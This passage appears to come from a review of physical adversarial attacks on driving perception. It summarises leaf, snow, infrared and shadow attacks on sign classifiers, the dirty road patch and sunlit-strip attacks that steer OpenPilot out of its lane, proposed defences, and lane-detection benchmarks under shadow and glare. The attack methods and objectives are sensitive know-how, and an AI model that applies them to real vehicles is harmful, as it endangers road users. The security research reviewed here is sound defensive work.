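*Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024), by Anthony Etim of Yale and Jakub Szefer of Northwestern University, also targeted LISA-CNN, but with leaves instead of shadows. Etim and Szefer digitally pasted a picture of a maple, oak or poplar leaf onto photographs of five US signs. A program tried many positions, several sizes and eight rotations, and kept the combination that made LISA-CNN give a wrong answer with the highest confidence.

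The search succeeded for 10 of the 15 pairs of sign and leaf. All three leaves worked on the merge, pedestrian crossing and turn right signs, one worked on the stop sign, and none worked on the yield sign. LISA-CNN misclassified the stop sign as a pedestrian crossing sign with 59 percent confidence.

The leaves ranged in size from about a tenth to half of the sign's area, measured as a square patch around each leaf. On a stop sign 75 centimetres across, those patches would have sides of about 22 to 48 centimetres, and few maple or oak leaves reach even the smaller size.

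*Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (Etim and Szefer, 2025) repeated the idea with snow. The researchers took Google Street View pictures of the same five types of sign and pasted on nine lumps of snow made with image generators. LISA-CNN classified all five unaltered signs correctly. With snow in the position chosen by the search, it misclassified 43 of the 45 pairs of sign and lump, and both exceptions involved the yield sign. It misclassified the stop sign with every lump, six times as a speed limit. The basic search took more than an hour and a half for each lump on the stop sign, so these positions do not represent random snowfall.

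Both experiments were entirely digital, with no photographs of real leaves or snowballs on signs. Neither tested whether people could still read the altered signs, which matters for the larger leaves because covering the symbol on a warning sign could confuse a driver too.

Attackers can also use light to change a sign's appearance without touching it. Yan and Yin list earlier attacks with projectors and lasers, but many of those patterns are visible to people. Recent work has therefore turned to near-infrared light, which people can't see but a camera without an infrared filter records. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, a peer-reviewed paper for the 2026 NDSS security symposium, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected computed patterns onto signs and drove past at up to 30 km/h. At that speed, the stop sign was classified as the speed limit they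 had chosen in 84.5 percent of the cropped frames. Their outdoor site had about 1,000 lux of ambient light, roughly that of a heavily overcast day, and in simulations the attack succeeded less often as the surroundings grew brighter. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) found similar limits in the preprint *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, which tested an infrared display mounted at the sign against 12 classifiers and detectors. The display does not work in bright daylight. In indoor daytime tests with a 30 km/h sign and the largest display, two classifiers were wrong in 77 to nearly 100 percent of frames at 10 metres but in only 2 to 17 percent at 5 metres. A correct reading at 5 metres may still be early enough for a speed limit.

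### How often would an ordinary shadow do this?

A success rate of 98 percent means that for 98 percent of the photographs, the search found at least one shadow that fooled the classifier, not that 98 percent of shadows did. An attacker needs only one such shadow, so the figure is useful for judging the risk of a deliberate attack. A manufacturer that wants to know how its cars will cope with shadows from trees and lamp posts needs the share of ordinary shadows that cause an error, which Zhong and colleagues did not measure.

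The search for a harmful shadow can have a high success rate even if the error rate in daily traffic is low. Suppose that only 1 in 100 shadows on a given photograph misleads the classifier. A program that tried 300 shadows at random would still have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding one that does. Particle swarm optimization should do better than random guessing, because it concentrates on shadows that have already lowered the classifier's confidence.

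In the simulation of the moving sun, the classifier misread the 30 km/h sign for less than three of the ten minutes, even though the researchers had computed the shadow to cause an error in the middle of that period. Shifting the shadow slightly was enough to make it harmless. However, this was only one simulated sign, and the shadows in the other seven minutes were not a representative sample of those cast by trees and buildings.

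Natural shadows also look different from the simulated triangles, which have sharp edges. The sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, so a shadow's edge gets blurrier as the object casting it gets farther from the sign. At 10 metres, the blur is about 9 centimetres wide, which is noticeable on a 75-centimetre sign. This blur might make a shadow less harmful or harmful in a different way, and only photographs of real signs could show which. The high accuracy on unaltered images doesn't answer the question, because the researchers had first removed the dark and shaded photographs. Lane-detection benchmarks come closer to testing shadows on the road surface under ordinary conditions.

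Even a low error rate would matter for a large fleet. If 1 in 10,000 shaded signs caused an error (again a made-up figure), a fleet that passed a million such signs a day would misread 100 of them.

The choice of classifier is the other reason for caution. The shadow, leaf, snow and infrared studies all include LISA-CNN as a target, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across four independent targets would be. The problem is clearest with the merge sign. Etim and Szefer altered it 13 times, with three leaves, nine lumps of snow and, in a further study, a shadow, and LISA-CNN classified it as "pedestrian crossing" every time. Both signs are normally diamonds with a black symbol, and almost anything that disturbs the small symbol probably pushes this network toward "pedestrian crossing". If so, the results reveal more about LISA-CNN than about leaves or snow.

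Zimmer and colleagues computed simulated infrared patterns to fool a small network that classifies German traffic signs. The patterns fooled that network in 95 percent of cases and also fooled three larger networks in 58 to 75 percent. But infrared patterns can be much more intricate than a triangular shadow, so these rates may not hold for shadows.

### Taking a vote with older photographs

Etim and Szefer also proposed a defence that relies on old pictures of a sign, which an attacker cannot alter. In *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024), they suggest that a car use its location to retrieve three earlier Street View images of the sign ahead. The car would classify those along with its own current image and accept the most common answer. It could download the old images before the trip, so the vote itself would take almost no time.

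They tested this on five US signs, adding a computed shadow to a recent Street View image of each. LISA-CNN misclassified all five shaded signs, with 78 to 94 percent confidence, but classified all 15 older images correctly. The vote therefore gave the right answer for all five signs. A version of LISA-CNN trained on images with random shadows, the defence Zhong and colleagues had proposed, got two of the five right.

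The perfect score follows almost automatically from the design, because the three old images outvote the current one whenever they agree. The defence should work just as well against stickers, leaves and snow, since it relies on stored information, much like a map with the signs marked on it, and what covers a sign today has effectively no influence on the result.

For the same reason, it fails when a sign has really changed. If a road authority lowers a limit from 45 to 25 mph, the camera reads 25, the three old images show 45, and the car uses 45. Once Street View photographs the new sign and that picture replaces the oldest of the three, the vote is tied two to two. The new limit wins only after a second visit. In the test, the three older images of the stop sign dated from 2016, 2019 and 2020, so a correction could take years. A newly installed sign has no older images, and some countries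 have no Street View coverage.

Etim and Szefer acknowledge these cases and suggest that the car issue a warning when the current image conflicts with the old ones or when there are too few old images. They note that a conflict need not mean an attack. A warning is more defensible than defaulting to the old images, but it doesn't settle what the car should do next. If a stop sign appears in every old image, slowing down is the cautious choice. If the speed limit differs between the old and current images, the car could take the lower value, though it would sometimes drive too slowly for the traffic around it.

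## Road patches and shaped sunlight in lane-keeping experiments

A car has to find its lane again in every camera frame, whereas it has to recognize a stop sign only once on each approach. To steer the car out of its lane, an attacker therefore needs a long run of errors in the same direction. Sato and colleagues calculated that one fooled frame moves a car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph, because OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can change. The car has to move about 2,400 times that distance to leave a highway lane.

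Errors that continue add up faster than this ratio suggests. If the steering wheel keeps turning at its maximum rate, the steering angle grows in proportion to the time t, the car's heading changes in proportion to t², and its sideways displacement grows in proportion to t³, as long as the angles stay small. OpenPilot's network processes 20 frames a second, so over 18 frames, or 0.9 seconds, the car moves about 5,800 (18³) times as far sideways as over one frame, which is on the order of a metre instead of a fraction of a millimetre.

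To cause such a run of errors, the attacker needs a pattern that keeps working in all the views it helps create. Expectation over transformation covers only distances and angles that the researcher picks in advance, but in lane centering the pattern itself affects which views occur.

### Predicting what the camera will record

Sato and colleagues called their method the *dirty road patch* attack. It computes a pattern for a large patch lying on the road, with the real lane lines still visible on it. The search takes thousands of rounds, and nobody can drive the same road again for each one. The researchers therefore started from a single ordinary recording of the road and edited its frames to show what the camera would have recorded with the patch in place. For each frame, their program goes through four steps:

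1. It converts the image to a bird's-eye view of the road and draws the patch on it.
2. It shifts and rotates this view to match the position that the car would have reached under attack.
3. It converts the result back to the driver's view and passes it to OpenPilot, which computes a steering angle.
4. It uses a *motion model* to calculate where that steering angle would put the car by the next frame.

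The motion model is a short set of equations that treats the car as a bicycle, with one front and one rear wheel. Given the car's position, heading and speed at frame t, written Sₜ, and the steering angle τₜ, it returns the next state:

Sₜ₊₁ = MM(Sₜ, τₜ)

The shift in step 2 is the difference between the car's state with the attack and its state in the original recording. Shifting the image leaves gaps at the edges, but the lane detection network receives only a crop from the middle, which has no gaps.

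### Bending the desired path

The researchers also needed a quantity for the search to change. Sticker attacks raise or lower the probability of a class, but a lane detector mainly outputs a set of lines. OpenPilot computes the steering angle, the obvious choice, with a controller that solves a small planning problem at every frame, and this step gives no usable gradient from the angle back to the pixels.

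Sato and colleagues went one step back in the chain, to the desired path that the controller tries to follow. Let ρₜ(d) be the sideways position of this path at distance d ahead of the car in frame t. Their *lane-bending* objective adds up the slopes of the path over all frames and distances:

f = Σ (over frames t) Σ (over distances d) ∇ρₜ(d) + λ‖Ωₜ‖ₚ

A straight path down the middle of the lane has a slope of zero everywhere. If the slope were 0.05 at every point, the path would be 1 metre to the side 20 metres ahead, and the controller would steer toward it. Raising or lowering the slopes bends the path to one side or the other. The last term penalizes strong patterns, as the size term does in the RP2 sticker attack.

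The slope has a usable gradient, unlike the steering angle. The software fits a polynomial to the detected lane points by least squares, which has a closed-form solution, and averages the left and right curves. The search can therefore calculate how changes to the patch's pixels affect the slope. After each update to the pattern, the program simulates the drive again, because a stronger pattern puts the car in a different place. The search stops when the simulated car has moved far enough sideways.

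The researchers measured what the motion model contributed by keeping the lane-bending objective but replacing the simulated drive with expectation over transformation for a single frame. The success rate fell from 100 to 50 percent of drives with the longest patches, and from 66 percent to zero with patches a third as long. They also tried a plain white line in the same area, a stronger version of the stickers that had misled a Tesla on a road section without lane lines. The best line found by exhaustive search succeeded in 54 percent of drives in the longest area and 2.5 percent in the shortest, so OpenPilot evidently did not follow just any extra line when real ones were visible.

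### From recorded drives to a real car

In the main experiment, Sato and colleagues used 40 ten-second clips recorded from a Toyota RAV4 in California, half on highways and half on local roads. They attacked each clip twice, once to steer the car left and once to steer it right, for a total of 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the simulated car left its lane within 2.5 seconds. The success rate was 97.5 percent with the faintest patterns and 100 percent with two stronger settings. The average time to leave the lane was between 0.886 and 0.903 seconds.

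The researchers simulated these drives from recorded video, and they used the same motion model to help produce the patterns and to test whether they worked. To check how much this mattered, they added random errors to the car's position. Even when the car was on average a metre from the position assumed in the search, 95 percent of the attacks succeeded.

The 2.5-second limit comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. It applies to braking for something on the road. A driver with both hands on the wheel might feel it turn and resist sooner, while a distracted one could take much longer. A driver might also notice the patch and take over beforehand. In an online survey, the researchers showed 100 people still images of the approach, and fewer than a quarter said they would take over before the patch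 took effect, even with the most visible pattern.

Sato and colleagues had no private track where they could put a patch on a road, so they tested the physical steps separately. First, they printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's own camera at them. The system output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees that the program had predicted. Without the patch, it output 0.9 degrees to the right. The angle stayed between 20 and 25 degrees under 12 lighting conditions, but the brightest was 1,210 lux, similar to a cloudy midday, and bright sunlight is about 90 times stronger. The camera also stood still, so the test covered single views and not a drive.

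In the next test, OpenPilot steered a car through a closed-loop driving simulation. In every run with the patch, from each of 18 starting positions, the car hit a concrete barrier on a highway at 65 mph and an oncoming truck on a local road at 45 mph. It hit neither in the runs without the patch. The simulated patch was 70 metres long, about twice as long as the longest in the recorded drives.

The last test used a real 2019 Toyota Camry with OpenPilot, but no patch. The researchers replaced the lane detection network's output with a sequence recorded in the simulator, and OpenPilot steered by it at about 28 mph. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all 10 trials with the recorded attack and touched none in 10 trials without it. Because the false lane lines were prerecorded, new camera images could not correct them. The trials show how the Camry behaves after lane detection fails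 in this way, but not whether a real patch would cause that failure.

The trials also showed how the car's other safety features responded. The lane departure warning stayed silent because it relied on the same false lane lines. The forward collision warning sounded in 5 of the 10 trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues suggest, based on the owner's manual, that Toyota's system brakes only when a collision is extremely likely. The boxes may also have contributed, since cardboard reflects radar poorly and produces different sensor readings from a concrete barrier or a truck.

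OpenPilot was the only production system whose code the researchers could examine, so they could not say whether the attack would work on a Tesla or a Cadillac. They compared three versions of OpenPilot's lane detection network, released at different times and with different designs. Patches computed for one version succeeded on the other two in 63 percent of drives on average. Patches might transfer less well to another manufacturer's software than they did between versions of OpenPilot.

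### A good benchmark score can hide a vulnerable detector

In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021), two members of the same group, compared four networks from different families to see whether some types of lane detector resist these attacks better than others. They attacked each network with a white-box road patch and with a single drawn line, whose position they chose by a black-box search. To treat the four networks alike, they replaced the lane-bending objective with the average position of all detected lines, weighted by the network's confidence in each.

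They measured the damage in two ways. The first was the usual F1-score on still images, restricted to the two lines of the car's own lane. The second was the share of 40 simulated highway drives in which the car moved at least 0.735 metres in the attacker's chosen direction within 2.5 seconds. In these drives, OpenPilot's controller steered the car using lane lines from each network in turn.

| Network | F1: no attack | F1: patch | F1: drawn line | Drives lost: patch | Drives lost: drawn line |
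|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT (anchor-based) | 88% | 29% | 63% | 78% | 90% |
| SCNN (segmentation) | 75% | 28% | 37% | 78% | 58% |
| UFLD (row-wise) | 77% | 8% | 35% | 75% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet (parameter-based) | 50% | 19% | 43% | 48% | 30% |

LaneATT had the best F1-score in every column but was one of the easiest networks to steer off course, and it failed the most drives under the drawn-line attack. PolyLaneNet failed the fewest drives under either attack, although it had the lowest F1-score without an attack.

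The two measures give different results because F1 gives weight to things that matter little for steering. Its 20-pixel test counts a point far ahead the same as one just in front of the car, although the near one matters more to the controller. It also ignores the direction of the error. The car settles slightly off-centre if both detected lines are parallel to the real ones but a little to one side, whereas it keeps turning if they slant. PolyLaneNet's lines tended to stay parallel to the real lane even under attack, so it could fail the 20-pixel test and still keep the car in its lane.

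Sato and Chen offer two possible reasons for LaneATT's trouble with drawn lines. The model predicts lanes from a set of straight reference lines, which a straight false line might match unusually well. It may also have adapted too closely to its training images, which were brighter and had more contrast than the video used for the drives.

PolyLaneNet's advantage is less certain than the table suggests. The network favours straight lines because most lanes in its training data were straight, and the test drives were on highways, which are also mostly straight. On a bend, this bias could steer the car off the road even without an attack. The simulation was also imperfect. Without an attack, the simulated car strayed more than 0.735 metres from the human driver's path in 5 percent of drives with PolyLaneNet and in 20 to 30 percent with the others. Sato and Chen attribute this partly to errors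 in the motion model and to human drivers who did not keep to the middle of the lane.

The transfer tests raise a more serious doubt about PolyLaneNet's apparent robustness. When success meant leaving the lane on either side, lines computed against PolyLaneNet succeeded in 48 percent of drives, while lines computed against LaneATT and tried on PolyLaneNet succeeded in 90 percent. Effective lines evidently existed in most cases, but the search against PolyLaneNet often failed to find them. PolyLaneNet's low figures are therefore partly due to the difficulty of attacking it directly, which an attacker can avoid by computing the lines against a different network.

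### Filters, and steering by the more certain line

Sato and colleagues tested five defences that alter the image before it reaches the network and so require no retraining: image compression, fewer colour levels, random noise, blurring, and an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it to resemble its training images. Strong settings reduced the number of successful attacks but also made the car leave its lane on ordinary drives. With settings mild enough for OpenPilot to handle every ordinary drive, the attack still succeeded in at least 99 percent of cases. Researchers had developed most of these defences against faint changes to individual pixels, and mild settings do little to a pattern many metres long.

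Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, changed how the car responds to the image rather than the image itself. They had noticed that OpenPilot's confidence in its lane lines drops sharply as the car approaches an effective patch, but stays fairly stable on normal roads. OpenPilot's network also predicts a path for the car, and the planner already relies more on this path when confidence in the two lane lines falls. This does not help under attack, because the patch eventually bends the predicted path as well.

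In the new design, a drop in confidence below a threshold switches on a second network that estimates how far off each lane point might be. It combines two sources of error:

σ²(total) = σ²(model) + σ²(data)

The data term covers noise in the image, and the network learns to predict it along with each point's position. The model term covers situations unlike the training data. To estimate it, the software runs the network several times on the same image, switching off a different random set of internal connections each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. If the predictions for one lane point are 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 metres to the left, the model term is fairly small. Predictions of 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7 metres have the same average but deserve much less trust because they vary more.

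The planner then moves each lane line toward the middle of the lane by its estimated error, which leaves a narrower corridor, and gives the more certain line more weight. If the errors along the left line add up to 3 and those along the right line to 1, the left line gets a weight of 0.25 and the right line 0.75. The final path mixes this cautious path with OpenPilot's original one:

path = (1 − c) × cautious path + c × original path

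Here c is the overall confidence, so the original path gets less weight as confidence falls. The system also stores the network's outputs for the last seven frames, a third of a second, and can use the highest-confidence one instead of the current one. It limits steering more tightly and adapts the car's speed.

Jiao and colleagues report that their system reduced the sideways deviation under attack by 55 to 90 percent compared with the original OpenPilot, on recorded drives and in a simulator. How much safer this makes the car depends on the original deviation and the road. If the patch would have moved the car by 1 metre, a 55 percent reduction leaves 0.45 metres. The car would stay in a highway lane but not in a narrow local one, where a deviation of 0.285 metres is enough to leave the lane.

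The defence relies on the patch lowering the confidence score. The original attack's objective contains only the slope of the path and the strength of the pattern, so nothing in it keeps confidence high. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for a pattern that bends the path while keeping confidence high. Such a pattern should be harder to find because it has to meet an additional condition, but the 2021 attack does not show how much harder.

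### Sunlit strips inside a shadow

Patches and drawn lines add something to the road surface, but *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, revised 2026) describes an attack that uses only sunlight. An object beside the road casts a shadow with gaps, which leave bright strips of sunlight on the asphalt. The researchers call these strips *negative shadows*, and a lane detector may detect them as painted lines.

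In the earlier simple brightness model, such a strip is five times as bright as its surroundings, the same contrast as white paint on a sunlit road. It is also as bright as real lane paint in the shadow beside it.

The researchers searched for effective strips with a *genetic algorithm*. It starts with a set of random strips, scores each one, keeps the better half and creates new candidates by combining and slightly altering the survivors. The program draws each strip on a road image by raising the lightness inside it, then runs three lane detectors: CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet. The score is

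0.5 × average overlap + 0.5 × share of detectors fooled

where overlap is the share of the strip that a detector labels as lane line. Suppose the overlaps are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and the first two detectors count as fooled. The score is then 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.58. Requiring one strip to work on three different designs should improve its chances on a fourth, such as OpenPilot.

A further experiment tested whether contrast was the cause. Of 2,000 strips at the highest brightness setting, 403 fooled TwinLiteNet, 211 fooled HybridNets and 263 fooled CLRerNet. The researchers then reduced the contrast inside each successful strip and left the rest of the image unchanged. The false line disappeared in 99.3, 99.1 and 84.4 percent of cases, respectively. When they made the same change to a similar area elsewhere on the road, the false line disappeared in only 18.1, 4.3 and 1.5 percent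 of cases.

This is good evidence that the detectors react to local contrast. The researchers give a narrower explanation, arguing that software that removes shadows before lane detection tends to leave bright areas inside a shadow untouched. They acknowledge that the experiment does not single out any particular shadow-removal method. The brightness model also suggests that a detector without such a step would face the same ambiguity.

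Even at the highest contrast, 80 to 90 percent of the 2,000 strips failed to fool a given detector. This is only slightly reassuring about accidental shadows, because the tested strips do not represent the gaps that fences and trees leave on real roads.

### Does the car follow the strips?

The researchers connected OpenPilot to CARLA, a driving simulator, and tried to make the car miss a left turn, drift into oncoming traffic or leave the road. A single strip never did this, even when OpenPilot reported it as a lane line, because the car soon returned to the real markings or the curb. The car left its lane only when false lines had replaced both boundaries. With the most effective strips, the attack succeeded in 93 percent of the speed and scenario combinations on average.

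These success rates are not comparable with those for the dirty road patch, because they include any departure from the intended path, however long it took. The researchers analysed reaction time separately and found that higher speeds left the driver less time to take over. In some of the slower cases, a driver would have had more than 2.5 seconds.

Two physical tests followed, both with a Comma 3X, a dashboard device with cameras that runs OpenPilot. In the first, the researchers moved the device by hand along a model road 1.65 metres long. OpenPilot began to detect the strips as lane boundaries after 63.5 centimetres when they were at about 40 lux, and after 10 centimetres at 757 lux. OpenPilot did not control the movement, so this test measured only detection.

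For the second test, the researchers mounted the device in a 2022 Honda Civic and drove it in real sunlight, in a closed-off area with two lane markings 20 metres long. OpenPilot first reported one strip as a lane line, then the other, and steered between them into cardboard barriers. This closed-loop test goes further than the Camry trials, in which the false lane lines came from a recording. But the researchers describe one run and give no success rate. The test lane was also only 1.6 metres wide, narrower than the car and less than half the width of a normal highway lane. OpenPilot may stop following markings more readily when they form such an implausible lane.

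To test whether people would notice the strips, the researchers showed simulated driving videos to 60 licensed drivers and asked them to press a key whenever something seemed abnormal. The drivers did not react to the strips in 83.6 percent of trials (80 percent in clear weather and 85 percent on a wet road). In clear weather, the strips raised the share of trials with a key press by only about 6 percentage points, from 14 to 20 percent.

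People unsurprisingly ignore a patch of sunlight on the road. In these videos, the simulator's own autopilot drove at 5 to 7 mph, and the participants had no steering wheel. The study measured whether the strips look suspicious but not how fast a driver would react when the car began to follow them, which matters more at Level 2.

### Giving the detector a memory

The researchers took images in which a strip had fooled a detector and applied four kinds of image filter that had failed against the dirty road patch. Random noise and blurring removed almost none of the false lines, and reducing the number of colour levels removed at most about 18 percent. The heaviest image compression removed 39 to 45 percent but visibly degraded the picture. At quality levels suitable for driving, compression usually removed less than 25 percent.

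Tracking lines over time worked better. The researchers used a *Kalman filter*, a standard method that predicts where a line should be from earlier frames and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. In its simplest form, the correction is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

where K is between 0 and 1 and determines how much a new measurement counts. This prevented the system from accepting a false line in 58.5 to 68.0 percent of cases, depending on the detector.

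Tracking limits the effect of a brief false line, but helps less if the line persists. Suppose K is fixed at 0.2 and a false line appears 1 metre from the real one. After one frame, the estimate has moved by 0.20 metres, and it soon returns if the false line disappears. If the false line remains for ten frames, or half a second at 20 frames per second, the estimate moves by 0.89 metres. A smaller K would slow this drift, but the car would also take longer to respond when a lane really shifts, for example at roadworks.

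The OpenPilot network that Sato and colleagues attacked also passed information from each frame to the next. This should make its lane lines more stable, but the patch still worked because it influenced many frames in a row. Comparing the detected lines with a stored map would avoid this problem, since neither a patch nor sunlight can change the map. Sato and colleagues considered this but pointed out that manufacturers would have to keep maps of every road's lane lines up to date. The car would also have to know its position precisely. If its estimate were half a metre off, correctly detected lines would disagree with the map, and the car could mistake the positioning error for an attack.

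## Natural shadows and wet-road reflections in lane-detection benchmarks

The shadow attack found its sunlit strips by searching, and most of the strips it tried had no effect. To test how lane detectors handle shadows and reflections that nobody has optimized to fool them, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled road images, real or simulated.

Shadows and water cause different kinds of trouble. A standard measure called Michelson contrast helps to show why:

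contrast = (paint − asphalt) / (paint + asphalt)

In the earlier brightness model, paint is five times as bright as the adjacent asphalt in both sun and shade, which gives a contrast of 0.67. Shadows interfere with lane detection by adding edges to the road and making the scene harder for the camera to capture. Water adds reflected light to both paint and asphalt, which lowers the contrast between them.

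### Bridges, fences and wires

An overpass shades the whole width of the road. If the bridge deck is 5 metres up and the sun is high, the edge of the shadow is about 5 centimetres wide, narrower than a lane line. This edge usually runs across the lane, so a detector should seldom mistake it for a lane line, and camera exposure is probably the bigger problem.

A camera can record only a limited range of brightness at one exposure setting. We can add this limit to the model by multiplying each brightness by the exposure and treating any result above 1 as pure white. Suppose, for example, that the road under the bridge receives 2 percent of full sunlight.

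| Surface | Exposure set for sunlight (×1) | Exposure set for shade (×50) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlit paint | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Sunlit asphalt | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Paint under the bridge | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Asphalt under the bridge | 0.002 | 0.10 |

With the first setting, paint and asphalt under the bridge differ by only 0.008, or about two steps on an evenly spaced scale of 256, and image noise can easily hide that difference. With the second setting, the road beyond the bridge turns uniformly white and its lines vanish. The camera has to adjust when the car goes under the bridge and again when it comes out, and the lines may disappear for the few frames this takes. Many car cameras reduce the problem by combining short and long exposures.

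Narrow objects cast shadows that look more like lane lines. When the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon, an 8-metre lamp post casts a shadow 45 metres long. Overhead wires cast dark lines, and a detector might also mistake the bright gap between two of these shadows for a marking, as with the strips of sunlight between rails.

However, the shadows of real wires are fairly faint. Seen from the road, a cable 2.5 centimetres thick and 8 metres up covers at most about 40 percent of the sun's disc. Its shadow is a soft band roughly 10 centimetres wide, about as wide as a lane line. A simulator that draws this shadow as a crisp, dark line would make it look more like a marking than it does in reality.

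### What a film of water does

On a wet road, the brightness model needs a second term for mirror-like (*specular*) reflection:

brightness = illumination × reflectance + mirror share × brightness of the mirrored object

The mirror share is the fraction of light that the water surface reflects like a mirror, and it depends strongly on the viewing angle. Smooth water seen from directly above reflects about 2 percent of the light. For a camera 1.3 metres above the road, the standard optical formulas give about 22 percent at a point 5 metres ahead, 45 percent at 10 metres and 76 percent at 30 metres. These values apply to standing water, and rough asphalt that sticks out of a thin film will reflect less. The increase with distance explains why distant lane lines tend to disappear first.

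The glare of 0.4 in the earlier example lowers the contrast from 0.67 to 0.29. A glare of 2, which a reflection of the low sun could easily produce, lowers it to 0.09. Wet asphalt is also darker than dry asphalt, which offsets part of this loss where there is little glare.

Lamps and headlights also cause problems on wet roads, because ripples and bumps in the surface reflect their light at slightly different angles, stretching each reflection into a long streak that points toward the camera. Zhang and colleagues point out that street lights are commonly white or yellow, the same colours as lane paint.

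Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, measured the loss of contrast on a closed test track in Austria. They drove a car with open-source driver-assistance software along a dry stretch and then through a test zone with a rain simulator and a bright lamp. The track had ordinary flat lane markings and structured ones whose texture lets water drain away. The table compares the dry stretch with the test zone. "Detected" is the software's probability of detecting the marking.

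| Conditions in the test zone | Flat: contrast | Flat: detected | Structured: contrast | Structured: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, rain | 0.25 → 0.06 | 88% → 71% | 0.19 → 0.09 | 76% → 81% |
| Dusk, glare, dry road | 0.23 → 0.24 | 91% → 81% | 0.21 → 0.18 | 85% → 77% |
| Dusk, glare, rain | 0.31 → 0.03 | 84% → 53% | 0.45 → 0.02 | 89% → 39% |
| Night, glare, wet road | 0.24 → 0.02 | 86% → 56% | 0.45 → under 0.1 | 95% → 87% |

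Glare on a dry road lowered detection by 8 to 10 percentage points, and rain in daylight lowered it by 17 points for flat lines but not at all for structured ones. With glare and rain together at dusk, detection fell by 31 points for flat lines and 50 for structured ones. Specular reflection should make the combined effect large, because a wet surface reflects much more of the lamp's light toward the camera than a dry one does.

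Contrast alone did not determine whether the software found a line. In daytime rain, the structured lines lost half their contrast, yet the software detected them slightly more often. Certad and colleagues could not identify a minimum contrast for reliable detection, which they think is because the software also uses other road features. They also recommend making structured markings mandatory. Two of the four researchers work for a company in the road-marking business, but the results at dusk with glare and rain do not favour structured markings.

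A different sensor would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Road Markings Segmentation from LIDAR Point Clouds using Reflectivity Information* (2022), researchers tried to find lane markings in the rain with a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser light. The lidar could not detect the road at all under a layer of water.

### Scores on real photographs

CULane is one of the most widely used lane-detection benchmarks. It contains 133,235 frames from more than 55 hours of driving with six vehicles. Its test images are divided into normal driving and eight difficult conditions, including "shadow" and "dazzle" (strong glare).

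CULane's F1-score is based on overlap between lines instead of the 20-pixel rule described earlier. The scoring program draws each detected line and each true line as a strip 30 pixels wide, and counts a line as found if the two strips overlap by at least half of their combined area. For two parallel upright strips, this allows a sideways error of up to 10 pixels.

*GFSR* (2026) introduces a detector of the same name and compares it with earlier ones. The table below shows F1-scores for some of them. Several come in more than one size, but the table includes only one version of each.

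| Detector | Normal | Shadow | Dazzle | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 90.6% | 66.9% | 58.5% | 66.1% |
| LaneATT | 91.7% | 76.3% | 69.5% | 70.8% |
| GANet | 93.7% | 78.3% | 71.8% | 73.9% |
| CLRNet | 93.7% | 82.5% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| CLRerNet | 94.0% | 83.7% | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| GFSR | 94.3% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.6% |

Detectors have improved much more in difficult conditions than in normal driving, where there was little left to gain. SCNN scores about 24 points lower in shadow than in normal conditions, and GFSR about 11. In dazzle, the gap has shrunk from 32 points to 18. Every detector in the comparison does worse in dazzle than in shadow. Another recent detector, *DiffusionLane* (2025), scores 74.78 percent in dazzle, so progress there seems to have slowed.

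Part of these gaps may have nothing to do with light, because the shadow images show different roads and traffic from the normal ones. The shadow category also has a single score, so the effect of a bridge's shadow can't be separated from that of a row of trees.

CULane has no category for wet roads. *PoseDriver* (2026) reports results on another dataset that has an extreme-weather category. Its mid-sized model scores 58.3 percent in that category, compared with 63.6 percent over all images. The category covers more than wet asphalt, and the scoring is more lenient, requiring an overlap of only 30 percent. Some researchers instead generate bad-weather images, including 5,000 rain images made from CULane's normal photographs for *HG-Lane* (2026). Results on such images depend on how accurately the image generator reproduces reflections.

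### The same road with and without the illusion

A simulator can render the same road with and without a shadow, so that the shadow is the only difference. *LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the first large lane-detection benchmark of this kind. It has 94 road scenes and 90,292 images, created in CARLA, the driving simulator from the OpenPilot shadow experiments. Of these images, 40,000 are ordinary ones for training detectors and 50,292 are for testing.

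The benchmark covers 14 types of environmental illusion, each at up to five levels of severity:

- **Shadow:** street lights, fences, rails and wires
- **Reflection:** sunlight, street lights and vehicles
- **Road damage:** cracks, repairs, tyre marks and guard rails that resemble lane lines
- **Traffic obstruction:** pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles that hide the lines

The researchers designed these scenes to be difficult but did not optimize them against any detector. In the 2024 version, five detectors lost an average of 5.37 percentage points of accuracy and 10.70 points of F1-score. LanEvil++, the extended version that Zhang and colleagues released in July 2026, uses the same images and adds two newer detectors, tests of vision-language models and a revised training method. The average losses are almost unchanged, at 5.27 points of accuracy and 10.49 points of F1-score.

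The next table shows how much accuracy and F1 the seven detectors lost on average under each kind of illusion. The F1 averages, and the accuracy averages for reflection and obstruction, were calculated from the published results for each detector.

| Kind of illusion | Altered images | Accuracy lost | F1-score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 6,441 | 7.20 points | 12.80 points |
| Reflection | 17,000 | 6.95 points | 13.39 points |
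| Traffic obstruction | 10,000 | 2.96 points | 7.20 points |
| Road damage | 2,600 | 2.59 points | 3.92 points |

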